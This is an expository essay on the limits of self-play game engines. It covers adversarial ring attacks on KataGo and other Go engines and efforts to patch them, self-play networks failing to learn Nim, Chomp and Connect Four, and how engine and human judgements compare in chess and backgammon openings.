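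Thirteen wins in 274 games is a low rate, but a 17-kyu player would normally win none. The rate probably understates how much of the weakness the engines share, because the attacker's search still predicted KataGo's replies, which often differed from those of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

People, who can adapt to a new opponent, did much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on KGS at the time. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones (extra stones placed on the board at the start), a lead with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move too. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, SAI (another open-source engine) and the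 Chinese company Tencent's FineArt.

AlphaZero may also be vulnerable to this kind of attacker. Wang and colleagues cite work by Finbarr Timbers and others, who trained a similar attacker against a faithful reproduction of AlphaZero. The attacker won 65% of games when the reproduction used 800 visits per move. This shows that AlphaZero can be exploited in Go, but not that it misjudges rings.

### Too few examples

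The engines may share this error because rings are rare in self-play, where neither side tries to capture a group that their shared network evaluates as safe.

KataGo's developers tested this explanation when they tried to repair the engine. From December 2022, they started about 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions that David Wu had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. The training had evidently lacked examples of rings, among other things.

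But the repair worked only against the attack it was based on. When Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, it began to win again, with a ring at the side of the board instead of in the corner. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on later networks, after the developers had added more positions. It also tested another repair, which had nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games in each round against the attacker, a far higher share than in the developers' repair.

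| KataGo network | Won by a newly trained attacker, 4,096 visits | Same attacker, 65,536 visits | Attacker's training computation, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000 visits) | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of repair | 59% | 42% | 26% |

The attackers in the table all win by capturing rings. (The rising percentages don't show that KataGo got worse, because each attacker had a different amount of training and went through a different series of opponents.)

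These attacks are nearly the same to a person. They differ in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, and someone who knows how to defend against one can defend against all of them. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on but did not reliably handle new ones. A lack of examples can therefore explain why the error arose, but it doesn't explain why the error persisted after KataGo had trained on so many.

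More self-play without ring positions does not seem to help either. Tseng and colleagues trained two new networks from scratch and tested them against the original attacker during training. Both became more vulnerable as they became stronger. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that an early version of KataGo resisted the ring attack better than later versions did. They think the early version survived because it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to rescue the ring. If so, the early version had the same weakness, and later training exposed it by removing those moves.

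### Counting around a ring

David Wu suggested a more specific cause. A convolutional network passes information about a group between neighbouring points, and in a ring that information can travel back to where it began. If the network can't detect that it has already counted these stones, it may count the same empty points several times and evaluate the ring as much safer than it is.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They built pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones completes or breaks a ring, while the safety of every group and the best move stay the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently. The internal differences were concentrated in two or three of the 256 channels of the 26th layer (a channel is one set of activations covering the whole board). Training on ring positions changed the same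 channels. So the ring shape itself affects KataGo's judgement, not just the size or difficulty of the fight. But these measurements can't show that the network counts anything twice.

If convolution causes the problem, a different type of network should not have it. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, the same general type of network that Leela Chess Zero adopted, and trained it from scratch through self-play. With enough search it played at about the level of the best professionals, and it won two of three games against professional players.

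The transformer had the same weakness. The original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% with the transformer using 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring constructed on an 11 × 11 board, where information doesn't have far to travel.

The writer gwern had suspected that convolution caused the error, but he conceded in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the institute FAR.AI, that he had probably been wrong. He added that the attack on the transformer looked different from the original, which might still have depended on convolution in some way. KataGo's developer replied that it was still an attack on a ring, and that the particular variant an attacker settles on may not mean much. An experiment by Tseng and colleagues supports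 the reply. They trained a small convolutional network with similar settings for comparison, and the attacker that had specialised in beating the transformer was also highly effective against it.

The transformer result shows that the error can occur without convolution. A broader form of Wu's idea could still be right, since a transformer might also build its judgement of a group from overlapping parts. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might solve the problem. They mention another team's network that combines convolution with a transformer and is more robust on a set of ring positions, though still vulnerable.

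### A shared way of learning

The transformer trained only on games that it or its smaller predecessors had played, and it still developed the weakness. This also helps to rule out shared training data, which could explain a habit common to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

As far as outsiders can tell, all these engines share AlphaZero's training loop, in which the network plays only against itself, though FineArt's makers have not published its code. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause of the error. With no opponent to expose it, the network can settle on a way of judging groups that works for nearly everything except rings.

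This is a reasonable conclusion, but they reached it by elimination. Neither team ran the direct test, which would be to train an equally strong engine in another way, for instance against a varied population of opponents, and see whether it misjudges rings. Self-play also can't be the whole cause, because the nine rounds of repair gave KataGo an opponent that did attack its rings, and it still lost to a new kind of ring. Most likely, self-play rarely produces the correction, and when someone supplies it, the network learns it too narrowly.

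One of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained exploited a weakness that doesn't involve rings, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a place where the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing, because recapturing would have repeated an earlier position. After KataGo's developers added such positions to the training, this attacker lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network.

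### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested. They left out the stronger networks of a larger design that KataGo began releasing that month, because their software would have needed extra work to run them. Their results therefore don't show how the networks of 2025 and 2026 would fare.

To show that the error is fixed, a newer network would have to hold out against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Good results against older attackers would not be enough. The May 2024 network had reduced one earlier attacker's wins from 65% to 3%, but a new attacker needed only a modest amount of extra training to win 75% of its games against that network. Training each such attacker has taken a fraction of the computation used to train KataGo, but that is still thousands of days of work for a single graphics processor.

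### What superhuman average play leaves open

This error may matter little in ordinary Go, where KataGo is clearly far stronger than people. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network Wang and colleagues attacked has a rating of about 5,100 with 4,096 visits, on a scale where the highest rating any person has reached is 3,877. By the usual formula, a player with that record rating would win about one game in 1,300 against it. The exact figure is uncertain because the estimate relies on long chains of games between engines.

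The reply is correct about playing strength. But ratings are averages over the games that players actually play, whereas a position's game-theoretic value depends on every possible move, including those no strong player would consider. Wang and colleagues give another example, a position they built by hand in which Black can win by following a simple rule: connect any two groups that White tries to separate, and otherwise connect any two that are still apart. KataGo, playing both sides, lost this position as Black 40% of the time.

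A shared error also limits what we can learn from several engines agreeing. Suppose that all of them misjudge the same share $s$ of positions, and that on the rest each is wrong at a rate $e$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ engines are all wrong about a position is then

$$P_n = s + (1 - s)\,e^n$$

If $s$ and $e$ are both 0.5%, a single engine is wrong about 1% of the time. The chance that two engines are both wrong is about 0.5%. With ten engines, the chance that all are wrong is still 0.5%, because extra engines reduce only the second term. If all the errors were independent, two engines would both be wrong only 0.01% of the time.

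The size of $s$ also depends on who chooses the positions. Rings are so uncommon in ordinary games that they contribute almost nothing to $s$, but they are normal in games against the attacker. Even in the losing games that the team's expert examined, the attacker had got KataGo to form a ring or come within one stone of forming one.

The ring attack has done limited damage to opening theory so far and hasn't refuted a single joseki. The attacker's opening moves are poor, and KataGo's evaluation that it is winning by move 10 is probably correct, since its losing mistakes come much later. Small-board results also look less vulnerable to the attack, because the original attacker won no games on boards smaller than 12 × 12. Agreement between engines is most trustworthy for openings whose main continuations stay within the kinds of position that come up constantly in self-play, where a wrong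 evaluation soon starts to lose games.

However, if the refutation of a popular opening led through a type of position that all these engines misjudge, they would all recommend the opening, and their agreement would not reveal the problem. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo can all be wrong about whether a ring is in danger, while a beginner who counts the empty points is right. Detecting such an error requires a check that doesn't share the engines' way of learning, such as a person, an attacker trained to look for refutations or, best of all, an exact solution.

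## Nim, Connect Four and Chomp, where the right answer is known

Nim is a children's game with an exact solution that anyone can work out on paper for any position in about a minute. Programs that learn it by AlphaZero's method do well on very small boards but get worse quickly as the board grows. With seven heaps of counters, their networks do hardly better at picking moves than random choice.

### Nim and the nim-sum

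Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins, so there are no draws. Charles Bouton published the complete solution in 1901.

You can tell who is winning at Nim by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play; otherwise, the player to move can win. The nim-sum, written with the symbol ⊕, records this in one binary number, with a 1 for each odd column and a 0 for each even one.

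Bei Zhou and Søren Riis, in *Impartial Games*, show a position with heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every count is even, so the nim-sum is 0 and the player to move loses. Any move changes one heap, so at least one of that heap's binary digits changes and that digit's column becomes odd. The opponent can then make all the columns even again by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in every odd column. This move is legal because the leftmost digit it changes goes from 1 to 0, which makes the heap smaller. The empty board has only even columns, and the player who faces it has lost.

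The Nim starting position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 is a win for the player to move. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the ones column has five 1s, the eights column has one, and the other two columns have an even number. The nim-sum is therefore 1001, or 9, and a winning move must reduce it to 0. Only the heap of nine has a 1 in the eights column, and both of its 1s must become 0, so the only winning move is to take the whole heap.

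### Hiding one heap

Suppose there are five heaps of at most seven counters each, and someone covers one of them. The hidden heap is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 7. Whatever the other four heaps contain, exactly one of these eight possibilities makes the nim-sum zero, so the player to move is winning with probability 7/8, even after looking at the visible heaps. If no heap can hold more than one counter, the probability is 1/2, and the winner depends only on the parity of the total number of counters (whether it is odd or even).

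In chess and Go, a network can start with a rough judgement based on part of the board and gradually improve it. If we cover a corner of a chessboard and White is a queen ahead on the visible squares, White is probably winning. In Nim, a rule that ignores one heap can be worthless, so there may be no partly correct rule to improve on.

This is not true of every Nim board. If the hidden heap can hold only 0 or 1 and the visible heaps have a nim-sum of 6, the player to move is winning either way. But we can tell this only because the hidden heap is limited, and we no longer can when all the heaps can be equally large.

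### Five, six and seven heaps

In 2017, the mathematician Harvey Friedman asked whether an AI system could discover perfect Nim play without being given the strategy. Zhou and Riis tested this with their own version of AlphaZero's training loop. They first published their results in 2022 and revised them in January 2026.

Their smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and they added heaps of 11 and 13 for the larger versions. They replaced the usual convolutional network with an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The search used 50 simulations per move with five heaps, 60 with six and 100 with seven. Because the nim-sum gives the right answer in every position, they could check both parts of the network directly.

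With five heaps, the policy network chose the winning move much more often than a random player would. With seven, it was nearly indistinguishable from random. The value network's accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones also fell:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "won" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
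| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The last column comes from counting the positions with a nim-sum of zero. For six and seven heaps it assumes a uniform sample, because Zhou and Riis tested 10,000 random positions. With five heaps, 384 positions have a nim-sum of zero, a tenth of the total, so a program that calls every position won would also be right 90% of the time. So the value network's 90% is no evidence that it had learned the game. Its training did not favour calling every position won, because the eventual loser is to move in about half the positions of any finished game. The policy results are more informative and show the same decline.

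The starting position with seven heaps has three winning moves: taking three counters from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven, or eleven from the heap of thirteen. (The paper lists taking seven from the heap of nine as a winning move, but it loses.) The policy network gave all the legal moves almost equal priors, and the value network rated the resulting positions close to 0. After 4.2 million simulations, the winning moves in the heaps of eleven and thirteen had each received about 1% of the visits. A program that worked backwards through all 645,120 positions, as endgame tablebases do for chess, could solve the game in seconds.

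### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of skill. A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent. An expert plays a best move in every position that can arise. A champion may need much less knowledge than an expert if it can steer the game into positions it can play well.

For example, a Nim board might have one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the larger heap, which leaves an even number of single counters. Each player must then take one counter at a time, so the first player can't go wrong. A program needs only that one opening move to become a champion. To become an expert, it must also play correctly when the heap of two is still there and any number of the single counters have gone. The right move then depends on whether the number of single counters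 left is odd or even.

The five-heap program was far from expert, even one move from the start. In the starting position, its policy network gave 97.9% of the prior to the right move, taking the heap of nine. Removing two counters from the heap of seven instead leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the only winning move is then to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The network gave 97.4% to taking eight. Its value network correctly rated taking eight as nearly certain to lose, but the search still tried the winning move only once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million.

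The program wouldn't play into this position after its usual first move, so self-play gave it little training there. A prior less concentrated on the wrong move would have done less harm. In a six-heap position where the network's highest prior was only 47.4%, on a losing move, the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations.

Zhou and Riis measured champion play by Elo ratings against earlier versions of the same program. These ratings rose with five heaps, rose more slowly with six, and levelled off with seven. Beating earlier versions of the same program is a much weaker test than the definition of champion play requires, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack show.

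### Is the network or self-play at fault?

When a player makes a mistake, the result of the game can label a lost position as a win. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing when it is trained to compute the parity of a moderately long string of digits. Self-play produces many wrong labels early on, because both players are still poor. The failure could therefore come from the games, the network, or the two together.

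To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the network with a table that stored separate priors and a separate value for each position on the five-heap board. They kept the search, self-play and training settings the same. The table chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's accuracy. Self-play had evidently produced enough good information on this board, but the network had failed to use it.

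A table learns each position separately, though, so it never has to find a rule. With 50 heaps, the same position would almost never come up twice, and a table would be useless. The experiment shows that self-play can correct a table's entries for positions that come up often enough, but not that it supplies good enough labels on larger boards, where the learner has to generalise.

In another experiment, the researchers used the same network on a modified version of the game. One player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, the other only from the second and fourth. The best plan for both is to take one counter at a time, so that their own supply lasts as long as possible. Within ten rounds of training, the network gave most of its weight to such moves.

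Zhou and Riis conclude that parity is the main obstacle. But this version of Nim is also far easier because taking a single counter is right in every position, so the policy network could learn that move without using any information about the board. A better comparison would be a game where the best move varies with the position but doesn't depend on parity.

### Chess positions that depend on whose turn it is

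Parity matters in some chess endgames. In zugzwang, a player would be safe if it were the opponent's turn, but every legal move makes things worse. Players therefore count their spare pawn moves to see who will run out first.

Zhou and Riis built a position like this and gave it to a network from Leela Chess Zero's T60 training run. On one side of the board, whoever moves first loses. On the other side, the pawns have a few moves left, and each player tries to make the last one, much as in Nim. White wins by moving a pawn from c3 to c4. Leela's policy network gave this move a prior of 20.7% and gave a2–a4, which loses, 50.4%. The value network rated both moves correctly, giving White a 90% chance of winning after c3–c4 and 18% after a2–a4. Leela's search chose the right move after only three positions.

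Another position came from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12. White can force checkmate in five moves, starting with a rook move to c2. Leela's prior favoured a rook check instead, and Leela did not find the mate even after searching more than a million positions. This is a serious oversight, but nothing suggests that parity caused it.

Zhou and Riis say that Leela generally struggles with zugzwang and similar themes, but they don't count how often. Their one clear parity example shows a bad prior that the search corrected almost immediately. That fits their explanation of why chess engines can play well despite such weaknesses, since a handful of pawn moves is short enough to search. The example is weak evidence that parity leads to lost games in chess.

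### Showing the network the previous position

Perfect play in Nim depends only on the current heaps, so a program shouldn't need to remember earlier moves. But memory can make the calculation easier. Suppose the heaps are 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces one of the 4s to 1. In binary, that heap has changed from 100 to 001, so the fours and ones columns now each have an odd number of 1s. The reply is to flip the same two digits in another heap, which turns the other 4 into a 1. A player who saw the opponent's move can find this reply without recalculating the nim-sum of all the heaps.

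In general, if the previous nim-sum was zero and the opponent changed a heap from $x$ to $x'$, the new nim-sum is just

$$\Delta = x \oplus x'$$

and the player needs a heap $y$ for which $y \oplus \Delta$ is smaller than $y$.

Riis (2024) tested this in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, using Nim with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. He trained two small networks on a million examples. In each example, a perfect player had just made the nim-sum zero and the opponent had then moved at random. Each example listed all the winning replies. One network received only the current position, and the other also received the previous one.

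The network with one position chose a winning reply about 8% of the time throughout training. The network with two positions reached 21% after one pass through the data and 54% after 23 passes. It stayed near 54% for a while, then reached 99% after 67 passes and almost 100% by the end. Riis thinks the pause came from a shortcut. The last digit of the nim-sum was 1 in about 54% of the examples, so a network that always assumed a 1 could get that far before it learned the exact rule.

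The effect was smaller in actual games. Without search, networks given two positions won 59.6% of 1,000 games against networks given one, and with 200 simulations per move they won 79.5% of 200 games. These games began from random positions, with no earlier zero position to return to. The network had learned how to keep a winning position but not how to reach one, which probably explains the modest margin.

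Riis also proved that a restricted kind of network, given only a single position, can't play perfect Nim on arbitrarily large boards. These networks have a fixed number of layers, and in each unit a limited number of inputs is always enough to trigger the output. That makes them equivalent to shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which can't compute parity for long inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary networks with unrestricted weights. It also doesn't explain why the LSTM failed, since an LSTM takes one step per counter and could in principle keep a running nim-sum. The difficulty there is finding the right weights through training.

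In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, the first version of his theory, Riis (2024) called practical success with several positions an open challenge. It is still open for self-play, because the two-position network learned from perfect answers to positions that a perfect player had set up. Friedman's question about discovering the strategy therefore also remains open.

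### Scoring Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) ran a similar check on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and try to get four of their own in a line. The first player can force a win, but only by starting in the middle column.

Chomp begins with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the top left square loses. The first player can always win on a board with more than one square. To see why, suppose the first player removes only the bottom right square and the second player has a winning reply. That reply would have removed the bottom right square anyway, so the first player could have played it at the start. The argument proves that a winning first move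 exists without showing what it is.

On a square Chomp board, the first player can win with a simple method. They take the square diagonally next to the top left one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answer each move in one with the same move in the other. Standard AlphaZero played exactly this way in the games that Kong and colleagues print for the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards. Nobody knows such a simple method for rectangles in general.

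The researchers trained three networks for each version of the program, each from a different seed, and used them to play 60 full games in total. They then checked the moves with an exact solver. They also tested 34 to 56 random positions for each game and board.

| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
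| Chomp, 9 × 10 | with solver's answers | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | with solver's answers | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | with solver's answers | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |

On both rectangular Chomp boards, standard AlphaZero made a losing first move in all 60 games. The rectangles lack the pattern of the square boards, where the program only had to find one good first move and then copy its opponent's moves. Board size can't be the reason, because 10 × 10 has more squares than 9 × 10.

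The Connect Four scores count some sound moves as mistakes. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, so a winning move counts as a mistake if a faster win was available. One standard game, which Kong and colleagues print move by move, has eight mistakes in 39 moves. Only five of them changed the result under perfect play, including the first move, which turned a win into a loss. The other three were sound by the definition in the opening section.

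### What the solver's answers repaired

The improved version differs from standard AlphaZero in one respect. Kong and colleagues added a term to the loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is small when the policy network puts its weight on the solver's best moves and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. The search and the rules for self-play did not change. This isn't a way for self-play to discover perfect play, since someone must already have the answers. It does show that a network of the same size could represent much better play than standard training had found.

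On 10 × 11 Chomp, the repair removed all the program's errors in full games, but the program still missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it looks more like a champion than an expert, although it had played only against itself. The larger board may have been easier because its one winning first move removes 72 of the 110 squares. On 9 × 10, the two winning first moves remove only six or nine of the 90 squares, which leaves much more of the game to play.

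Kong and colleagues also tried Riis's idea on the rectangular boards by giving the network the three most recent positions, but it did not help. In full games, the program found the best move 48.3% of the time on 9 × 10 and 46.3% on 10 × 11, and it did worse than standard AlphaZero in random positions. A move in Nim changes one number, but a move in Chomp can remove a whole region, and that change doesn't show which reply is right.

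Wrong labels may be part of the problem. In the standard Connect Four games, the player to move won from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver classed as lost, because the opponent failed to take advantage. Training on these games would train the value network to rate those positions as good. However, wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because the improved program played better even though the share of such positions was slightly higher in its games, 17% compared with 14%.

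### Short training and unusual games

The Connect Four result is the most open to doubt. Kong and colleagues trained on 14,000 games of Connect Four and 7,000 of Chomp, compared with 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's first run. They tested only the final networks and didn't vary the amount of search or the network's design. A network trained for longer might well learn to start in the middle column. Because they measured only the errors that remained after short training, we don't know at what point more training would have stopped helping.

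This objection is weaker for Nim. The five-heap board has only 3,840 positions, and a table learned most of the right moves from the same amount of self-play. Riis trained the network that takes one position as input on a million perfectly labelled examples, repeated 200 times, and it did not improve. More training of the same kind wouldn't obviously have helped, though the network was small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and a larger or different one might do better.

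Nim and Chomp are also unusual because they are impartial. Both players always have the same moves available, whereas in chess each player moves only their own pieces. The Sprague–Grundy theorem says that every impartial position in which the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. Nim is therefore a fair test for impartial games, but we can't infer from it how well self-play learns chess or Go. According to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), an article from Riis's own university, the findings don't diminish what self-play has achieved in those games.

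Connect Four is not an impartial game, but the result there could be due to short training. So the clearest evidence that self-play gets stuck comes from games where the right move depends on an exact property of the whole board and a partial rule helps little or not at all. In chess and Go, partial rules usually help, as learning the value of material early helped AlphaZero.

Some fights in Go require an exact count, including the ring fights that KataGo misjudges, but nobody has shown that this error has the same cause as the failure in Nim.

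## Why the engines and humans agreed where they did

People and self-play engines arrived separately at the main chess openings and at similar values for the pieces. But the engines misjudge ring-shaped groups in Go, which people judge correctly, and self-play networks mostly failed to find the rule for Nim that people have known since 1901. The agreement may have arisen because the rules leave only one good answer, because search corrects everyone's mistakes, because the engines share a training method, or because human knowledge reached the engines after all.

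The table compares the main cases and adds three games. Backgammon is a race that depends partly on dice, Hanabi is a cooperative card game, and in Diplomacy seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and need temporary allies.

| Case | Is there a single sound answer? | How far does search reach? | Does training visit such positions? | How independent are the learners? | Did they agree? | Were they right? |
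|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main chess openings | Probably several | Far short of the end | In every game | AlphaZero saw no human games | Largely | Unproven |
| Reply to the Ruy Lopez | Probably at least two | Far short of the end | Often | Four runs of one method | Split two against two | Probably all four |
| Early 3-3 invasion in Go | Unknown | Far short of the end | Constantly | The engines share a method | Engines yes, professionals only later | Unproven |
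| Four-piece chess endgames | One or several, all known | Often to checkmate | Probably unevenly | Leela against exact tables | In nearly every position | Leela nearly always |
| Fair komi on 7 × 7 Go | One value for each scoring method | Part of the way | Probably not all the key lines | KataGo did not train on the human solutions | Under area scoring only | Probably KataGo |
| Ring-shaped groups in Go | Yes, by counting | Usually too short | Very rarely | The engines share a method | With each other, not with people | Engines wrong |
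| Nim with seven heaps | Known exactly | Too short at the start | Yes | Network against a formula | No | Network close to guessing |
| Backgammon openings | Usually one, often by a tiny margin | One or two moves | In every game | Expert concepts, but no expert moves | On some rolls | Mixed |
| Hanabi conventions | Many equally good ones | No search | Only with their own partners | Separate runs | Often not | Only with their own partners |
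| Seven-player Diplomacy | Probably many | One turn | Only against copies | Separate runs | No | Only among their own copies |

### What the rules settle

If the rules cause AlphaZero and human players to agree on openings, changing a rule while keeping the training method should change the openings. This happened when DeepMind removed castling from chess, so the rules explain a good part of what AlphaZero has in common with human players.

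The rules can lead engines and humans to the same move only if the alternatives lead to a worse result. Four AlphaZero runs split evenly between two replies to the Ruy Lopez, probably because both hold the draw. In Nim, the rules completely determine the right moves, yet the networks still didn't learn them, so whether a learner finds the right answer also depends on what corrects its mistakes.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

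Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero's play by testing the network from the 40-day run without search. The network played the move with the highest prior, and they rated it in a tournament with earlier programs.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
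| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search, five seconds per move | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points here. By the usual formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program, though the formula is unreliable over so large a gap. The network alone was still almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors, so it had evidently learned much of what search finds during training.

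The experiment removed search only from play, after the network had learned from 29 million games that used it. AlphaZero's prior favours the standard chess openings before any search begins, so search during a match can't be the reason it opens as people do, but search during training could be. To test that, we need a program that learned with hardly any search, and backgammon has had one since the early 1990s.

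### Learning backgammon from the next position

In backgammon, two players move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, as the dice allow. An opponent who lands on a lone checker, called a blot, sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins one point, or two (a gammon) if the opponent has not taken any off, and rarely three.

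Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a network that taught itself this game. For each roll of the dice, TD-Gammon evaluates the position after every legal move and plays the one with the best expected result. The first version looked no further ahead than that. After each move, training changes the network's weights $w$ by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

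where $Y_t$ is the prediction at move $t$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the prediction at move $k$. If the winning chances rise from 0.5 to 0.6 after a move, the network raises its earlier predictions too. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the prediction one move further back gets 70% of the correction and the one before that 49%. At the end of the game, the real result takes the place of $Y_{t+1}$. Corrections therefore spread backwards from finished games, as in AlphaZero, but no tree search improves the moves along the way.

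Tesauro's backgammon network, TD-Gammon, began with random play, and its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games it was hitting exposed checkers and making safe moves. A version that received only the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about equal to Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and received inputs that encoded expert concepts. The new network had neither, and reached that level through self-play with almost no search.

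The self-play network became much stronger when Tesauro added Neurogammon's expert inputs. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players in 1991. A later version lost by one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. The later versions also had more training and looked two moves ahead, so the results don't separate the effect of search from the effect of training.

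Tesauro suggests that dice made search less necessary. They force the program into varied positions. Without dice, self-play can settle into a narrow range of positions where a bad strategy seems to work, so AlphaZero needs added noise to vary its games. Dice also mean that a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the winning chances only a little, whereas in Nim, removing one counter can turn a certain win into a certain loss.

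He also explains how the program could play well despite inaccurate evaluations. They were often off by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between many good and bad moves. But the positions a player chooses between on one turn are alike, so the network's errors on them are similar and it still ranks them correctly.

### Three verdicts on an opening move

TD-Gammon's best-known departure from human theory is how it plays the 1 in the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. According to Tesauro, experts had for thirty years almost always "slotted", moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. The opponent hits this lone checker with 15 of the 36 rolls. If the opponent misses, the player can usually add a second checker and hold one of the most valuable points on the board.

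TD-Gammon preferred to split the two checkers furthest from home by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout analysis, in which the program plays each position to the end thousands of times with different dice. A few leading players tried the split and won with it. Tesauro reports that by 1995 almost all players chose the split, and the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

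The old consensus may have been less solid than this account suggests. In *Backgammon Openings*, Keith (2006) quotes favorable comments on the split from books published in 1969, 1975 and 1976. He also gives results from GNU Backgammon and shows how often people made each play on an online server between 1994 and 2004. GNU Backgammon is stronger than the programs of the early 1990s. Equity is the average number of points the player can expect to win.

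| Roll | Play | Share of human games | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | slot | 35.6% | +0.0088 |
| 2-1 | split | 60.1% | +0.0045 |
| 4-1 | slot | 20.3% | −0.0063 |
| 4-1 | split | 74.5% | +0.0024 |
| 3-1 | make the 5 point | 99.9% | +0.1670 |
| 4-2 | make the 4 point | 99.8% | +0.1234 |

(With 2-1 and 4-1, the player also brings a checker down from the 13 point with the larger number.)

GNU Backgammon's results matched TD-Gammon's on 4-1 but not on 2-1, where the old human choice was slightly ahead again. Keith reports that most experts had returned to it. Even on 4-1, the gap between the two plays had been shrinking as programs improved.

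With 2-1, the plays differ by 0.0043 points a game. Single games vary so much that a player would need more than 800,000 games with each play to detect the difference reliably from results alone. If the margin between human players is similar, a few tournament victories could not have shown that the split was better. Players were probably trusting the program or one another.

Tesauro's examples of opening play are all disagreements, so the clearest cases of agreement come from Keith's table. With an opening 3-1 or 4-2, almost everyone makes a second home point, and the program evaluates the result as a large advantage. Human players and programs agree easily where a good play gains a large advantage, but their preferences change where two plays are nearly equal, as may have happened with the 3-3 invasion in Go.

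GNU Backgammon isn't a fully independent check on TD-Gammon. *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, a page comparing programs' evaluations, notes that the stronger programs still use the same neural-network approach. TD-Gammon is known to underestimate its chance of losing a gammon in certain positions. *the neural net backgammon programs* confirms this with an expert's testimony, and its writer believes that other programs share the weakness. If the error applied to these openings, it would favour the slot, which loses about 1% more gammons, so it can't explain why TD-Gammon preferred the split.

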